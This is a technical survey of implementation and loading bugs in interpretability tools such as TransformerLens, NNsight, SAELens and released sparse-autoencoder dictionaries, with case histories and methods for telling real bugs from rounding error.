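e^(zᵢ − c) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ − c) = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, the guide to these settings, warns that logits won't match Hugging Face's after processing and gives folding as the reason. But the same page calls folding mathematically equivalent, so the shift must come from centring. Comparing probabilities instead of logits would avoid the problem.

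Some analyses are correct only with processed weights. Direct logit attribution measures how much each part of the model contributes to a token's logit by multiplying that part's output by the token's column of the unembedding. Suppose an attention head writes (1, 1), the column is (1, −1), and the final scale γ is (2, 1). With raw weights, the product is 1 − 1 = 0, so the head seems to contribute nothing. With γ folded in, the column becomes (2, −1) and the product is 1, which is right because the real model applies γ before the unembedding. Both products leave out the division by the standard deviation, which is the same for every part.

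Other analyses need the raw weights. The tuned lens, a trained tool for reading a prediction from a middle layer, applies the final normalisation itself, so the Tuned Lens tutorial loads GPT-2 with folding turned off. A user who left folding on, as it was by default in the past, would risk applying the scale twice. An SAE or probe needs the setting its developers used when they collected its training data, but its file format doesn't require them to record that setting.

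In version 3, a user can turn the processing back on by calling `enable_compatibility_mode()`. This overwrites the weights, and undoing it requires reloading the model. In a notebook, activations saved before and after the call don't match, even though the model is in the same variable.

Even mathematically equivalent transformations introduce rounding differences. These matter most in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If two experts score almost equally, a tiny difference can change which one the model uses. For Mixtral in half precision, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports logit errors with a standard deviation of around 0.002, and recommends skipping the weight processing or using higher precision.

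### Issues labelled "implementation-inaccuracy"

TransformerLens' maintainers use the label "implementation-inaccuracy" when the library computes something different from what the model should. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists 100 tracker entries up to about October 2024 in *GitHub / TransformerLensOrg/TransformerLens issues and pull requests*. A later listing has another 100, up to about February 2025. Most of the entries are pull requests (proposed code changes), and 59 are issues. Six of the issues have the label (four of 36 in the first listing and two of 23 in the second), and all six were open when the index recorded them.

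The maintainers probably didn't label every such fault. Four more titles describe a similar problem: different logit attributions for Gemma 2, padding that doesn't match Hugging Face's, strange output from Bloom models when caching is on, and a normalisation step that may differ from Llama's source code. Including them gives 10 of 59, or 17%. Mismatches with the original model were therefore a regular part of the maintainers' work. The lead maintainer at the time opened one of the six labelled issues, under the title "Qwen model implementation is too inaccurate". These are small numbers from old listings, and like the shares from other trackers, they can't be turned into a defect rate. No published study appears to have counted such faults.

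Issue #693 reported that the logits of Gemma 2 2B's chat version didn't match Hugging Face's. Entry #694 corrected Gemma 2's attention scale and probably addressed the same fault. The model divides every attention score by this scale before turning the scores into weights. With the wrong value, every head spreads its attention a little too evenly or too narrowly, but the model can still write fluent text. TransformerLens' release notes list support for Gemma 2 2B in version 2.3.0 and the correction in 2.3.1, so the fault affected that model only briefly. The note for 2.3.1 begins "Nice little bug fix!" and doesn't give the size of the error or suggest rerunning analyses. AFNI's change log was just as uninformative about its cluster-size fix. Issue #693 was still open about two months later, so either the fix was incomplete or nobody had closed the issue after the fix.

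In #844, a user reported that Llama 3.3 70B "does not work", although the library had supported the model since version 2.11.0. The same user wrote the fix, which came out in 2.15.0. Similarly, version 2.8.0 added settings for Llama 3.1, and 2.8.1 had to correct the model's position encoding. Llama encodes a token's position by rotating parts of the token's vectors, and a number called the rotary base sets the speed of rotation. If the base is wrong, the model misrepresents the distance between tokens.

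Issue #778 is about whether TransformerLens has Gemma 2's attention layers in the wrong order. Google's *Gemma explained* (2024) describes the model as alternating between local attention, which covers only the most recent 4,096 tokens, and global attention, which covers the whole prompt. In MaxText, a Google library for training language models, the local layer comes first in each pair. If TransformerLens put the global layer first, every layer would have the wrong kind of attention.

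Swapping the two kinds of layer changes nothing on prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, because both kinds attend to the same text at that length. Most interpretability experiments use much shorter prompts, so the fault doesn't affect their results, but tests with short prompts would never find it. It could affect experiments on long documents or on long transcripts of an AI agent at work. In the February 2025 listing, the issue had been open for about three months without a comment, and TransformerLens' release notes mention no fix up to version 2.15.1. TransformerBridge should avoid the problem because it takes the order of the layers from Hugging Face's model.

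Release notes don't always show which results an improvement affected. The notes for 2.9.0 list "accuracy improvements" that bring several models closer to Hugging Face's behaviour, and those for 2.10.0 describe another large gain in accuracy, mostly from replacing one function for multiplying arrays. Neither set of notes includes a figure, so anyone with a result from version 2.8 would have to rerun the experiment to learn whether the result had changed.

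Comparing the library's output with Hugging Face's can't catch faults in the analysis functions built on top of the model. An older Ecosyste.ms listing includes one such fault, in apply_ln_to_stack. This function is supposed to apply the final normalisation to each part's contribution before a researcher attributes a logit to it. For types of normalisation it didn't support, it returned the contributions unchanged, without an error. Version 2.3.0 added support for RMSNorm. Until the developers dealt with the fault, an attribution on a model with an unsupported type of normalisation could look complete and be wrong, even if every activation was correct.

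### Telling a bug from rounding

Two correct implementations of the same model seldom agree to the last digit, because computers round after every operation and the implementations perform operations in different orders. A small mismatch between TransformerLens and Hugging Face may therefore come from rounding rather than a bug. TransformerLens' guide for adapter writers, *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, explains how to tell the difference.

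To remove harmless causes of disagreement, the developer first runs both models in 32-bit arithmetic, with the plain version of attention and the adapter's weights unprocessed. Faster versions of attention can hide bugs. The developer then compares the two models' outputs at the embedding, at each layer and at the logits. The bug is in the first stage where the outputs differ. If the models match with unprocessed weights but not with processed ones, the developer turns on folding and the centring steps one at a time.

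The guide lists the usual causes in order of frequency but gives no counts. Some involve the query, key and value vectors that attention computes for each token. Attention compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens before it to determine how much of each one's value to take in.

| Cause, most frequent first | Symptom |
|---|---|
| Wrong base or scaling for rotary positions | Logits are wrong everywhere, but queries, keys and values are close |
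| Wrong number of key and value heads, or wrong reshaping | Attention output drifts, though queries and keys match |
| Missing scaling of the embeddings (Gemma, T5) | Embeddings and the first layer are wrong |
| Missing offset in the final RMSNorm | The residual stream is off by a constant factor |
| Missing cap on the logits | Logits are flat or stuck at extremes |
| Missing cap on attention scores | Each head attends to a single token |
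| Wrong name for the small constant in RMSNorm | Very small errors after normalisation |
| Gated feed-forward block treated as an ordinary one | The first feed-forward output is wrong |
| Biases assumed in a model that has none | Drift connected with the biases |
| Hooks in the wrong place for an unusual layout | Drift only after weight processing |

Almost all of these errors come from settings or wiring that differ between model families, not from deep mathematical mistakes. Most leave every activation with the right shape.

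With 32-bit arithmetic and plain attention, the largest difference between the two models' outputs is typically below 5 × 10⁻⁵, and a difference of 10⁻⁴ or more is suspicious. One of the faster kinds of attention raises the normal difference to 5 × 10⁻⁴. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for large models, differences of up to 10⁻² are normal, so someone comparing two libraries in that format could miss an error of 10⁻³.

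A small difference could come from a bug or from rounding, and its size alone isn't enough to tell which. The guide's solution is to repeat the comparison in 64-bit arithmetic. A 32-bit number holds 24 significant binary digits and a 64-bit number holds 53, so rounding errors should shrink by a factor of about 2²⁹, or 500 million. A difference of 3 × 10⁻⁵ would drop to around 10⁻¹³ if rounding caused it, but would stay about the same if a bug did.

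The small constant in RMSNorm shows why the test is useful. The model divides by √(m + ε), where m is the average squared entry and ε prevents division by zero. Suppose m is 1 and the correct ε is 10⁻⁶, but the library uses 10⁻⁵ because it reads the setting under the wrong name. The result is off by about 4.5 parts in a million, so a logit of 10 would be off by 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. That is below the normal noise level, but the error would remain in 64-bit. An error this small is unlikely to change any conclusion, but it would be about 100 times larger if m were 0.01.

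The test can find only the errors that its prompt triggers. The guide recommends starting with a single token, on the grounds that most adapter bugs already appear there, and its sample script for a quick check also uses one token. But a single token can attend only to itself, so in an ordinary model its attention weight is 1 whatever its query and key are. A one-token test therefore misses a wrong rotary base (the most frequent cause in the guide's list), a wrong attention scale and a missing cap on attention scores. The guide also tells developers to go on to longer prompts, but they would need one of more than 4,096 tokens to detect the fault in #778.

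### Faults inside the wrappers

TransformerBridge wraps the original code, which should remove most of the causes in the table. But to put hooks inside attention, it often has to recompute that step with its own code, which can introduce errors. The commit messages in the TransformerLens repository describe several of these errors. Most come from one large merge around July 2026 that added dozens of architectures, with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 as a co-author of the code.

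The bridge already had a bug that could leave dropout on. Dropout randomly sets some values to zero during training and should be off when anyone uses the finished model. The bridge's wrappers were always in training mode, so the recomputed attention step applied dropout for any model whose settings included it, and the same prompt gave different activations each time. Most recent models set dropout to zero, which may be why the bug lasted until a small test model with a dropout of 0.1 exposed it.

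The developers found other faults while testing new adapters. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 encodes position by rotating neighbouring pairs of entries, whereas Llama pairs entries from the two halves of the vector. The bridge used Llama's rule for both, which changed ERNIE's logits by up to 13.6. The developers also found that the logits of Microsoft's BitNet would be off by hundreds if the bridge left out a normalisation step inside attention. Anyone who compared the logits with the original model's would probably notice errors this large.

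Weight processing caused a fault that was harder to detect. Arcee's Trinity models normalise a layer's output a second time before adding it to the residual stream, and folding isn't valid for that layout. The adapter passed its tests on a tiny model with random weights, but on the real 6-billion-parameter model, folding raised the prediction loss from 2.34 to 10.87. The probability of a typical correct token fell from about 1 in 10 to about 1 in 50,000. The tiny model probably hid the fault because the scales in an untrained model usually all start at 1, and folding in a scale of 1 does nothing. Checks of the real model's plain output, hooks and generated text also failed to reveal the problem with processed weights.

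A fault in the adapter for StarCoder2, a model for writing code, was closer to a true silent defect. The adapter gave some biases the wrong shape during processing, which shifted log-probabilities by 0.0322, equivalent to changing a probability by about 3%. Nobody would notice that in generated text, and it was barely above the project's tolerance of 0.03. The automatic checks missed the fault because the only ones that process the weights also compare the bridge with the old HookedTransformer, and the developers had turned that comparison off for the whole batch. They found the fault in a later review, and fixing it reduced the difference to about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

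A model can also be marked as verified when one of its modes is known to be wrong. For VaultGemma, Google's model trained with formal privacy guarantees, compatibility mode shifted the logits by 9.6 even with every weight-processing step off. The developers recorded the evidence, left the compatibility-mode phase out of the model's tests, and marked the model as verified on the rest. This was open and reasonable, but a researcher who sees only the word "verified" could turn on compatibility mode without knowing that it changes the model's outputs.

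### When Transformers changed what a layer returns

Before version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers, a layer in Llama or Qwen returned a tuple (a short list of objects) with the activations as the first item. From 4.54 on, it returned the activations directly as a tensor (an array of numbers). According to Dumas, this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

Researchers using NNsight had learned to write `output[0]` to get the activations out of the tuple. Python also accepts this expression for a tensor, but there it returns the first slice. If a researcher runs 32 prompts of 20 tokens each through a model whose activations have 4,096 entries per token, the activations form a tensor of shape 32 × 20 × 4,096.

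| Transformers version | What the layer returns | What output[0] selects |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4.54 | A tuple containing the 32 × 20 × 4,096 tensor | All 32 prompts |
| 4.54 and later | The 32 × 20 × 4,096 tensor | The first prompt, 20 × 4,096 |

Suppose the researcher adds a steering vector with 4,096 entries to output[0]. PyTorch will add it to every token in either array, which steers all 32 prompts in the old version but only the first in the new one. If steering raises the refusal rate by 64 percentage points on the prompts it reaches, the average over the batch in the new version rises by only 64 / 32 = 2 points. The researcher would probably conclude that the vector hardly works.

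Reading activations can go wrong in the same way. A script meant to average output[0] over all prompts and tokens would still produce a vector of 4,096 entries, but from 20 tokens instead of 640. A steering vector made from the difference between two such averages would depend on only one prompt per batch. A script that uses three indices to select the last token of every prompt would crash immediately, because the new array has only two dimensions.

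The old code still gives the right answer with one prompt, because the first slice of a batch of one contains the whole batch. Many people test a script on a single example before running it on a full batch, and that test would have passed.

Dumas gives no list or count of the affected experiments, and nnterp exists partly to prevent this kind of problem, so "many" is one well-placed developer's impression. The mechanism is certain enough, though, and the experiments to check are those that used Llama or Qwen with Transformers 4.54 or later, took `output[0]` from a layer, and ran more than one prompt at a time.

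nnterp caught the change on the day of the release because it runs a few tests whenever it loads a model. It checks that each module's output has the expected shape, that attention probabilities add up to 1, that changing an activation changes the model's output, and that skipping a layer doesn't let later tokens affect earlier ones. The shape check is the natural one for this fault. nnterp also has its own way of getting a layer's output, which returns the full tensor whether or not Hugging Face has put it in a tuple. Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks that can miss subtle bugs. A wrong rotary base, for example, would pass all four.

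Hugging Face's Transformers library keeps changing, and had reached version 5.22.2 by 6 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes*. To support version 5, TransformerLens's developers had to handle a renamed rotary setting, a function that now treated a list of tokens differently, and a new shape for the scores that choose between experts. The old HookedTransformer ran its own forward pass, so a change in what Hugging Face's layers return couldn't affect it.

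## Case histories of errors in released dictionaries and neuron explanations

A researcher can read a model's activations correctly but then run them through a faulty dictionary. The best-documented dictionary faults are in a set of 12 SAEs for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied closely. Joseph Bloom released the SAEs on 2 February 2024 in the post *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Each has 24,576 latents and reads the residual stream at the start of one of the model's 12 layers.

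People still build on released dictionaries and neuron explanations. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for SAEs with many scored labels on Neuronpedia and found only one, Bloom's SAE for layer 8.

### A training bug that a smaller dictionary hid

A latent that never fires usually stays dead. These SAEs use ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero, so a small change to the encoder's weights leaves a dead latent's output at zero, and those weights get no gradient. Bloom used a remedy from Anthropic called ghost gradients. When a latent has not fired for 5,000 training steps, the code adds a loss term that trains it to reconstruct the part of the activation that the SAE misses. In that term, the latent's output should be exp(z), where z is the number the encoder computes before ReLU. The exponential has a positive slope everywhere, so the encoder gets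 a gradient even when z is negative.

Bloom's code computed exp(ReLU(z)) instead. For a dead latent at z = −3, the two formulas give:

| Formula | Output | Slope with respect to z |
|---|---|---|
| exp(z), as intended | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| exp(ReLU(z)), as released | 1 | 0 |

Because the slope was zero, the encoder got no gradient and the latent stayed dead. The decoder did get a gradient, but since every dead latent output exactly 1 on every token, the extra term pushed all their decoder columns in the same direction, which was of little use. The formulas agree for positive z, so a test using only positive numbers would have passed.

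A reader reported the bug within a day. The finished weights don't show which formula produced them, so the reader had probably looked at the training code, which Bloom had published with the SAEs.

Bloom had missed the bug because Bloom had also made the SAEs smaller at about the same time. The previous SAEs had about 50,000 latents and took 20 hours to train on a billion tokens, with three pauses to restart dead latents. The new ones had half as many latents, took three hours to train on 300 million tokens, and had few dead latents. Bloom credited ghost gradients, but a smaller dictionary tends to have fewer dead latents anyway.

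Bloom then ran ablations, training runs that change one part at a time, which showed that ghost gradients had not been working as intended, that the SAEs were "still quite good", and that a correct version would leave fewer latents dead. The update gives no figures, but the post's table gives some idea of the damage. In layers 0 to 3, between 80% and 86% of latents were alive, and from layer 4 on, nearly all were. That makes about 18,000 dead latents out of 295,000, or 6%. The ghost gradient term acts only on dead latents, so the bug probably wasted part of each early-layer dictionary without distorting the rest.

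The error did more damage to the post's advice than to its SAEs. Bloom had listed ghost gradients first among the three changes that made training more efficient, and anyone who copied the method and the code would have relied on a component that did nothing for the encoder.

### A failed replication in the comments

One commenter, who had trained SAEs with a different library, evaluated two of Bloom's and got very different results. The intact model's loss is about 3.3.

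| Layer and measure | Bloom's post | First attempt | Second attempt, on Bloom's dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, reconstruction loss | 3.33 | 5.95 | 6.45 |
| Layer 1, variance explained | 98% | 92% | 95% |
| Layer 1, L0 | 14.7 | 17.5 | 15 |
| Layer 1, latents alive | 83% | 54% | 46% |
| Layer 7, reconstruction loss | 3.45 | 4.29 | 4.38 |
| Layer 7, variance explained | 93% | 82% | 86% |
| Layer 7, L0 | 57.3 | 65.4 | 59.2 |
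| Layer 7, latents alive | 100% | 95% | 96% |

A loss of 3.33 means the model gives a typical correct token a probability of about 1 in 28. At 6.45, the probability is about 1 in 630. Yet L0 roughly matched, and at layer 1 the variance explained fell by only three points in the second attempt. Someone who checked only L0 and variance explained would have thought the replication had succeeded.

The commenter gave 50/50 odds that the bug was Bloom's and suggested padding as the cause. Researchers fill out short texts in a batch with dummy tokens, and including these in the average can make the loss look too low, but Bloom used hardly any padding. Bloom first suspected that the published figure came from too small a batch, but an evaluation on more text gave similar results. GPT-2 also wrote about as well with an SAE's reconstruction in place as without it, which would be hard to explain if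 the loss were really 6.45.

Bloom then thought there was an 80% chance that a simple bug explained the difference, most likely the use of the wrong activations. In Bloom's numbering, SAE 1 reads the residual stream before layer 1, so using the output of layer 1 would be off by one layer. The commenter replied that NNsight and TransformerLens had given the same activations, and that the similar L0 figures also made this explanation less likely. The dataset was another possible cause. Switching to OpenWebText, which Bloom had trained on, improved the variance explained but made the loss at layer 1 worse.

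The next idea looked right for a while. Bloom's encoder subtracts the decoder's offset from the activation before doing anything else:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

At the commenter's suggestion, Bloom loaded one of the commenter's SAEs. The results were terrible, but they became reasonable when Bloom added b_dec back to the input. Bloom inferred that the commenter's code never subtracted b_dec, but it did. The same correction helped with only some of the commenter's other SAEs, and Bloom withdrew the explanation. The commenter suspected that Bloom had mishandled b_dec while converting the SAEs from one library's format to the other's, but nobody in the thread confirmed this.

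Logan Riggs, another SAE researcher, traced the problem to passage length. Bloom had trained and evaluated the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, but the commenter's script used passages of any length. Riggs showed that the reconstructions got much worse after the 128th token. When the commenter limited the passages to 128 tokens, Bloom's results replicated.

The likely reason is that GPT-2 adds a separate learned vector to the activation at each position, so an SAE trained only on positions 1 to 128 has had no training on the vectors for later positions. The commenter's SAEs were also trained on passages of at most 128 tokens, but they did not get worse in this way. They were for Pythia, which encodes position by rotation inside attention. The explanation would also fit the larger error at layer 1, where fewer layers have mixed the position vectors with other information. Nobody in the thread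 tested it by training on longer passages, though Bloom planned to.

The average over all positions understates the loss at later ones. If every test passage had been 1,024 tokens long (GPT-2's maximum), the first 128 tokens would make up an eighth of the total. Those tokens have a loss of 3.33, so the rest would need an average loss of (6.45 − 3.33/8) / (7/8), or about 6.9, to bring the overall average to 6.45.

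The post's list of training settings omitted the context length. Neuronpedia now lists a context size of 128 on the pages for the layer 1 SAE, so a careful user can find it there. The commenter suggested reporting the loss at both the training length and arbitrary lengths, because people who ran the SAEs on ordinary text would see them "go off the rails pretty quickly".

### Smaller errors in the same thread

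The search turned up several errors in how both people had measured quality. Bloom had calculated the variance of the activations without subtracting their average, as *Llama Scope* does, but the corrected figures were very close to the originals.

Both had also averaged the squared error over the entries of the activation instead of summing it, as the usual definition does. This makes GPT-2's figures 768 times too small and Pythia's 512 times too small. The commenter's 0.81 for layer 7 corresponds to a squared error per token of 0.81 × 768, or about 620. Averaging doesn't affect comparisons within one model, but an error of the same total size would appear 1.5 times as large in Pythia as in GPT-2.

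The commenter's low share of live latents came from testing on only 8,192 tokens. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 has about a 44% chance of never firing in a sample that small.

The thread also contains three incompatible accounts of Bloom's training loss, which balances reconstruction error against a penalty on the latents' values. Doubling the size of the activations doubles the penalty. According to the post, it also quadruples the reconstruction term, so later layers, where activations are larger, get less pressure to be sparse. Bloom offered this as an explanation for why L0 rises with depth. The commenter thought the code divided the squared error by the variance, in which case the reconstruction term would not grow at all. Another reader quoted a line that divided by the square root of the variance and asked whether the root was a mistake, but got no reply. With the root,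 the reconstruction term doubles along with the penalty, so the balance stays the same at every scale. If the quoted line was used to train these SAEs, both other accounts were wrong and Bloom's explanation fails.

Sorting the faults by the four possibilities set out earlier (wrong code, wrong loading, use outside the intended conditions, and a failed method) gives quite different remedies:

| Fault | Kind | Remedy |
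|---|---|---|
| exp(ReLU(z)) in ghost gradients | Wrong training code | Fix the code and retrain |
| Uncentred variance | Wrong scoring code | Recalculate the figure |
| Squared error averaged over 768 entries | Wrong scoring code | Recalculate, and rescale the penalty before training again |
| Live latents counted on 8,192 tokens | Wrong scoring code, on the user's side | Use more text |
| The commenter's SAEs failing in Bloom's code | Probably wrong loading | Redo the conversion |
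| Passages longer than 128 tokens | Use outside the intended conditions | State the limit, or train on longer passages |

The context limit is the hardest to classify. Calling it user error would be unfair, because users can't be expected to stay within a limit that the release doesn't document.

One complaint in the thread was about error from the method itself, which no bug fix would eliminate. Even on short passages, the worst SAE raised the loss by almost 0.3, which one reader compared to the gap between Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Bloom welcomed the comparison and was bothered that SAEs didn't do better, pointing out that in DNA sequencing even a small error can make the result useless. Another commenter argued that monitoring a model or explaining a narrow task doesn't require such accurate reconstructions.

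### OpenAI's GELU error

Before SAEs became popular, researchers tried to explain individual neurons, the units in a layer's feed-forward block. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each neuron. A simulator model then used the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token, and the explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI released the activations, explanations and scores.

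Some of those activations are slightly wrong. In GPT-2, a neuron's output is its input passed through a function called GELU:

GELU(z) = z × Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Since Φ is slow to compute, programmers use approximations. GPT-2 uses one based on the hyperbolic tangent. Ecosyste.ms' *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* reproduces a note from the function's inventors about a simpler one, z × sigmoid(1.702z), which they call fast but "somewhat inaccurate".

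SourcePulse's *automated-interpretability*, a summary of OpenAI's repository, lists among its caveats a bug in the GELU used to run the GPT-2 models, which caused minor discrepancies in the activations. This second-hand account doesn't give the size of the discrepancies or the version of GELU that OpenAI used. For a sense of scale, at z = 2 GPT-2's version gives 1.955 and the simple sigmoid version gives 1.936, a difference of about 1%. Errors in earlier layers carry into later ones, so the total discrepancy could be larger.

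A discrepancy of that size is unlikely to overturn the paper's results. In a sample of 400 neurons from GPT-2 XL, Chen found that GPT-4's simulations scored 0.16 on average, where 1 is perfect. Explanations that weak have much bigger problems than a 1% error in the activations. The discrepancy is more likely to cause problems for someone who combines OpenAI's stored activations with freshly computed ones, or who finds a mismatch and spends days looking for a bug in their own code.

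Checks on the stored files can't reveal this kind of fault. Chen recalculated GPT-4's score for every neuron in the sample from the stored predictions, and matched the published figures to within 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. But the calculation treats the stored activations as the truth, so the scores would have matched whichever version of GELU had produced those activations. The only real test is to rerun GPT-2 with the correct function. One user complained that OpenAI had supplied stored activations without a working example of how to compute them, which would have made that test harder for outsiders.

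OpenAI's team did have help with checking, and Bills and colleagues thank Cathy Yeh for examining the code and raising concerns about tokenisation. The GELU fault was an error in the producer's code, and the remedy is either to release new activations or to add a warning. A warning takes less work, but copies of the repository don't always include it. At least one public copy still describes the data without mentioning the bug, presumably because its owner made it before OpenAI added the notice.

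### Faults in the tools that score explanations

Neuronpedia uses a different test, called fuzzing, for its labels. A language model receives an explanation and short passages with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Chen examined 1,001 stored runs of this test on 500 random latents from Bloom's layer 8 SAE and found that a rule that doesn't use the explanation could pass the test.

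Neuronpedia cuts most passages to 17 tokens around the token where the latent fires most strongly. That token is in the middle in 91.3% of the passages where the latent fires. The rule "answer yes if the middle token is marked" gets a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of passage) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Neuronpedia had not stored which tokens it marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the code. If the marks in the negative examples were at random positions instead, the rule would get 0.880, which is not clearly better than the models. But a rule that only counts the marks, regardless of position, gets 0.969.

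That is a flaw in how the test data was built. Delphi, EleutherAI's tool for writing and scoring explanations, also has ordinary bugs. Its setting `center_examples=True` produces passages that are not centred, because a code change swapped the two branches. The swap removes the middle-token shortcut by default, although the way Delphi marks its negative examples creates a different one. More seriously, Delphi resets its random seed before drawing the examples used to write an explanation and again before drawing those used to test it. As a result, 10 of the 50 test passages for every latent had already been shown to the model that wrote the explanation. Chen did not measure how much this raises scores.

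In 112 of the 1,001 runs, the score Neuronpedia displays also differs from the one Chen recalculated. The difference is small on average, 0.845 against 0.838.

Chen tested whether the shortcut had changed which latents look well explained. A commercial model called Jev predicted activations for 49 latents, both on Neuronpedia's cropped passages and on ordinary text cut at random points. Its average score was 0.478 on the cropped passages and 0.331 on the ordinary text, and 44 of the 49 latents scored lower on the ordinary text. The latents still ranked fairly similarly on both, with a correlation of 0.732, and the preregistered test did not show that cropping had reordered them. So a high score for one label is weak evidence that the label is right, though comparisons between labels may still be valid. With 49 latents and one scorer, the test could have missed a moderate reordering.

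Chen's first attempt to recompute the latents omitted the start-of-text token, and the recalculated values had a median correlation of only 0.082 with Neuronpedia's. With the token included, the median correlation was 0.978. GPT-2 produces a very large activation at the first position, whatever the token there. If the start-of-text token is missing, the first real word gets that activation, at 29 times the typical size, and accounts for a median of 84% of the SAE's total output. The dictionary is fine and this is a loading error, but a user who made it would still get a list of active latents for every passage.

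### What SAELens fixed

Bloom's code became SAELens, which now loads dictionaries from many groups. The dictionaries come in different formats, and the SAELens documentation invites users to contribute loaders for other libraries. Each loader has to translate names, offsets, thresholds and scales correctly.

The SAELens release notes for September and October 2025 list frequent fixes. Safety CLI, a company that checks Python packages for security problems, hosts copies of older notes. The notes seldom describe what a user would have seen, so most entries in the last column below are inferences from the notes' wording.

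| What SAELens fixed | Fault before the fix | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling of activations in training (2024) | Normalisation did not work | Wrong numbers |
| Start-of-text token in one data-loading mode (6.13.1) | Asking for the token had no effect | Wrong numbers |
| Old TopK SAEs (6.12.3) | The loader converted them incorrectly | Wrong numbers, or a crash |
| BatchTopK inputs (6.16.2) | The code mishandled arrays with three or more dimensions | Wrong numbers, or a crash |
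| Matryoshka training (6.16.3) | The code differed from another library's version | A different SAE from the one intended |
| Width of Llama Scope's "32x" SAEs | SAELens had the wrong number of latents | A wrong description, or a crash |
| Device setting for some attention SAEs (2024) | The code always asked for Apple hardware | A crash on other machines |
| Start-of-text setting in tutorials (6.14.1) | The notebooks looked for it in the wrong place | Probably a crash |
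| A mistyped line in the main SAE file (6.12.2) | Users got a misleading warning | Correct numbers |

The Llama Scope entry probably did little harm, because a loader that expects the wrong number of latents will usually fail as soon as it reads the weights. The mistake is easy to make because the names are so similar. A "32x" dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the activation has entries, which is 131,072 for Llama 3.1 8B, while the "32k" dictionary has 32,768.

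The start-of-text fault could have mattered much more, because if a user asked for the token and SAELens left it out, every passage would have begun with the kind of distorted activation Chen found. The fault applied only when a user chose not to join short texts into longer ones, and the notes don't name any SAE it affected.

On 13 October 2025, SAELens added training for Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones. On 18 October, its developers changed the code to match dictionary_learning, another SAE library. Anyone who trained a Matryoshka SAE with SAELens in those five days may want to retrain it.

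SAELens's developers have repeatedly repaired how it handles scaling, which suggests that scaling is easy to get wrong. Many SAEs train on activations divided by a constant, so that the same settings suit every layer. After the 2024 repair to rescaling, SAELens began building the constant into the weights at the end of training, according to Safety CLI's copy of the notes. Later it also began saving the constant with unfinished SAEs, and deleting it once the weights included it, which should stop a loader from applying it twice. In October 2025 the developers added a test of this step for every type of SAE.

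Tests can be faulty too. One of the 2024 fixes removed a comparison that was always true, so that part of the test could not fail.

Some errors never reached a release because the developers fixed them in the same merge that introduced them. While adding temporal SAEs, a newer type of SAE, they had to fill in missing encoder weights, add a scaling factor and correct the layer numbers for Llama. In the same merge, they added a test that compared the whole result with the original implementation.

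### Scaling errors in Llama Scope and Gemma Scope

*Gemma Scope* and *Llama Scope* both trained on rescaled activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains how this works for Gemma Scope. The SAE trains on x/C, where C is a constant that makes the average squared length equal to 1. Leaving out a detail about the offset, each latent starts from

z = W_enc(x/C) + b_enc

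and stays at zero unless z passes a threshold θ. To make the SAE accept raw activations, its developers can multiply through by C:

Cz = W_enc x + C·b_enc

Every latent is now C times larger, so the threshold has to become Cθ and the decoder's offset C·b_dec. If C is 100 and someone forgets to scale the threshold, every latent with z between θ/100 and θ will activate when it should be zero. The output would still have the right shape, and many of the strongest latents would still be correct.

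Lieberum and colleagues made this conversion before releasing Gemma Scope, so its SAEs accept raw activations. But they did not publish the constant C, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* had to estimate a new one for each layer to train the SAEs further.

*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning changes a model's activations, found that SAELens's encoding function took raw activations, while Llama Scope's thresholds were set for rescaled ones. The study ran its whole analysis both without rescaling and with the scale built into the weights, and reached the same conclusions. The decoder's error was still about 10,000 times the variance of the activations, although the Llama Scope team had reported that about 90% of the variance was explained. The study attributed the error to an inconsistency in the loader,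 discarded the reconstruction figures, and used only the encoder.

The encoder may have been wrong as well. With rescaling, the study measured an L0 (the average number of active latents per token) of about 1,500, and took this as a sign that Llama Scope is much denser than Qwen Scope, a similar suite for Alibaba's models. But *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the released weights directly and measured between 32 and 35 active latents per token in Llama Scope dictionaries of the same size. The two papers used different text and may have used different layers, but those differences probably don't explain a 40-fold gap. If the released weights already included the scale, applying it again could have pushed many extra latents over their thresholds. Nobody has confirmed this explanation. If it is right, the agreement between the two runs is less reassuring, because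 it may be that neither used the setting the dictionary's developers intended.

Gemma Scope's users have made loading errors too. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), which studies failures of AI agents, lists five bugs in its own code, three of which could have produced false conclusions. In one, the software processed the model's weights in a way that changed the residual stream the SAE read. (If the library was TransformerLens, the cause must have been a step other than centring, which TransformerLens skips for Gemma models.) L0 looked normal, but the researchers found the mismatch after investigating a reconstruction error of 8.65.

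Fixing the bug lowered the error only to 8.58. The error had been high mainly because the experiment's design invalidated the method of dividing the error by the variance. The researchers found a real bug by investigating a misleading figure, and a rule such as "accept the SAE once the error looks normal" would not have helped them.

The other two bugs were outside the dictionary. A converted version of the model OLMo 3 had an attention weight that nobody had filled in, so it gave identical activations for different prompts. The researchers caught this by checking that different prompts produce different activations at the last token, and they now run that check before every probe experiment. The third bug let the agent's output run past the end of its turn, which turned the action "d1" into "d1user". This made the unedited model look worse than it was, so every edit would have looked like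 an improvement.

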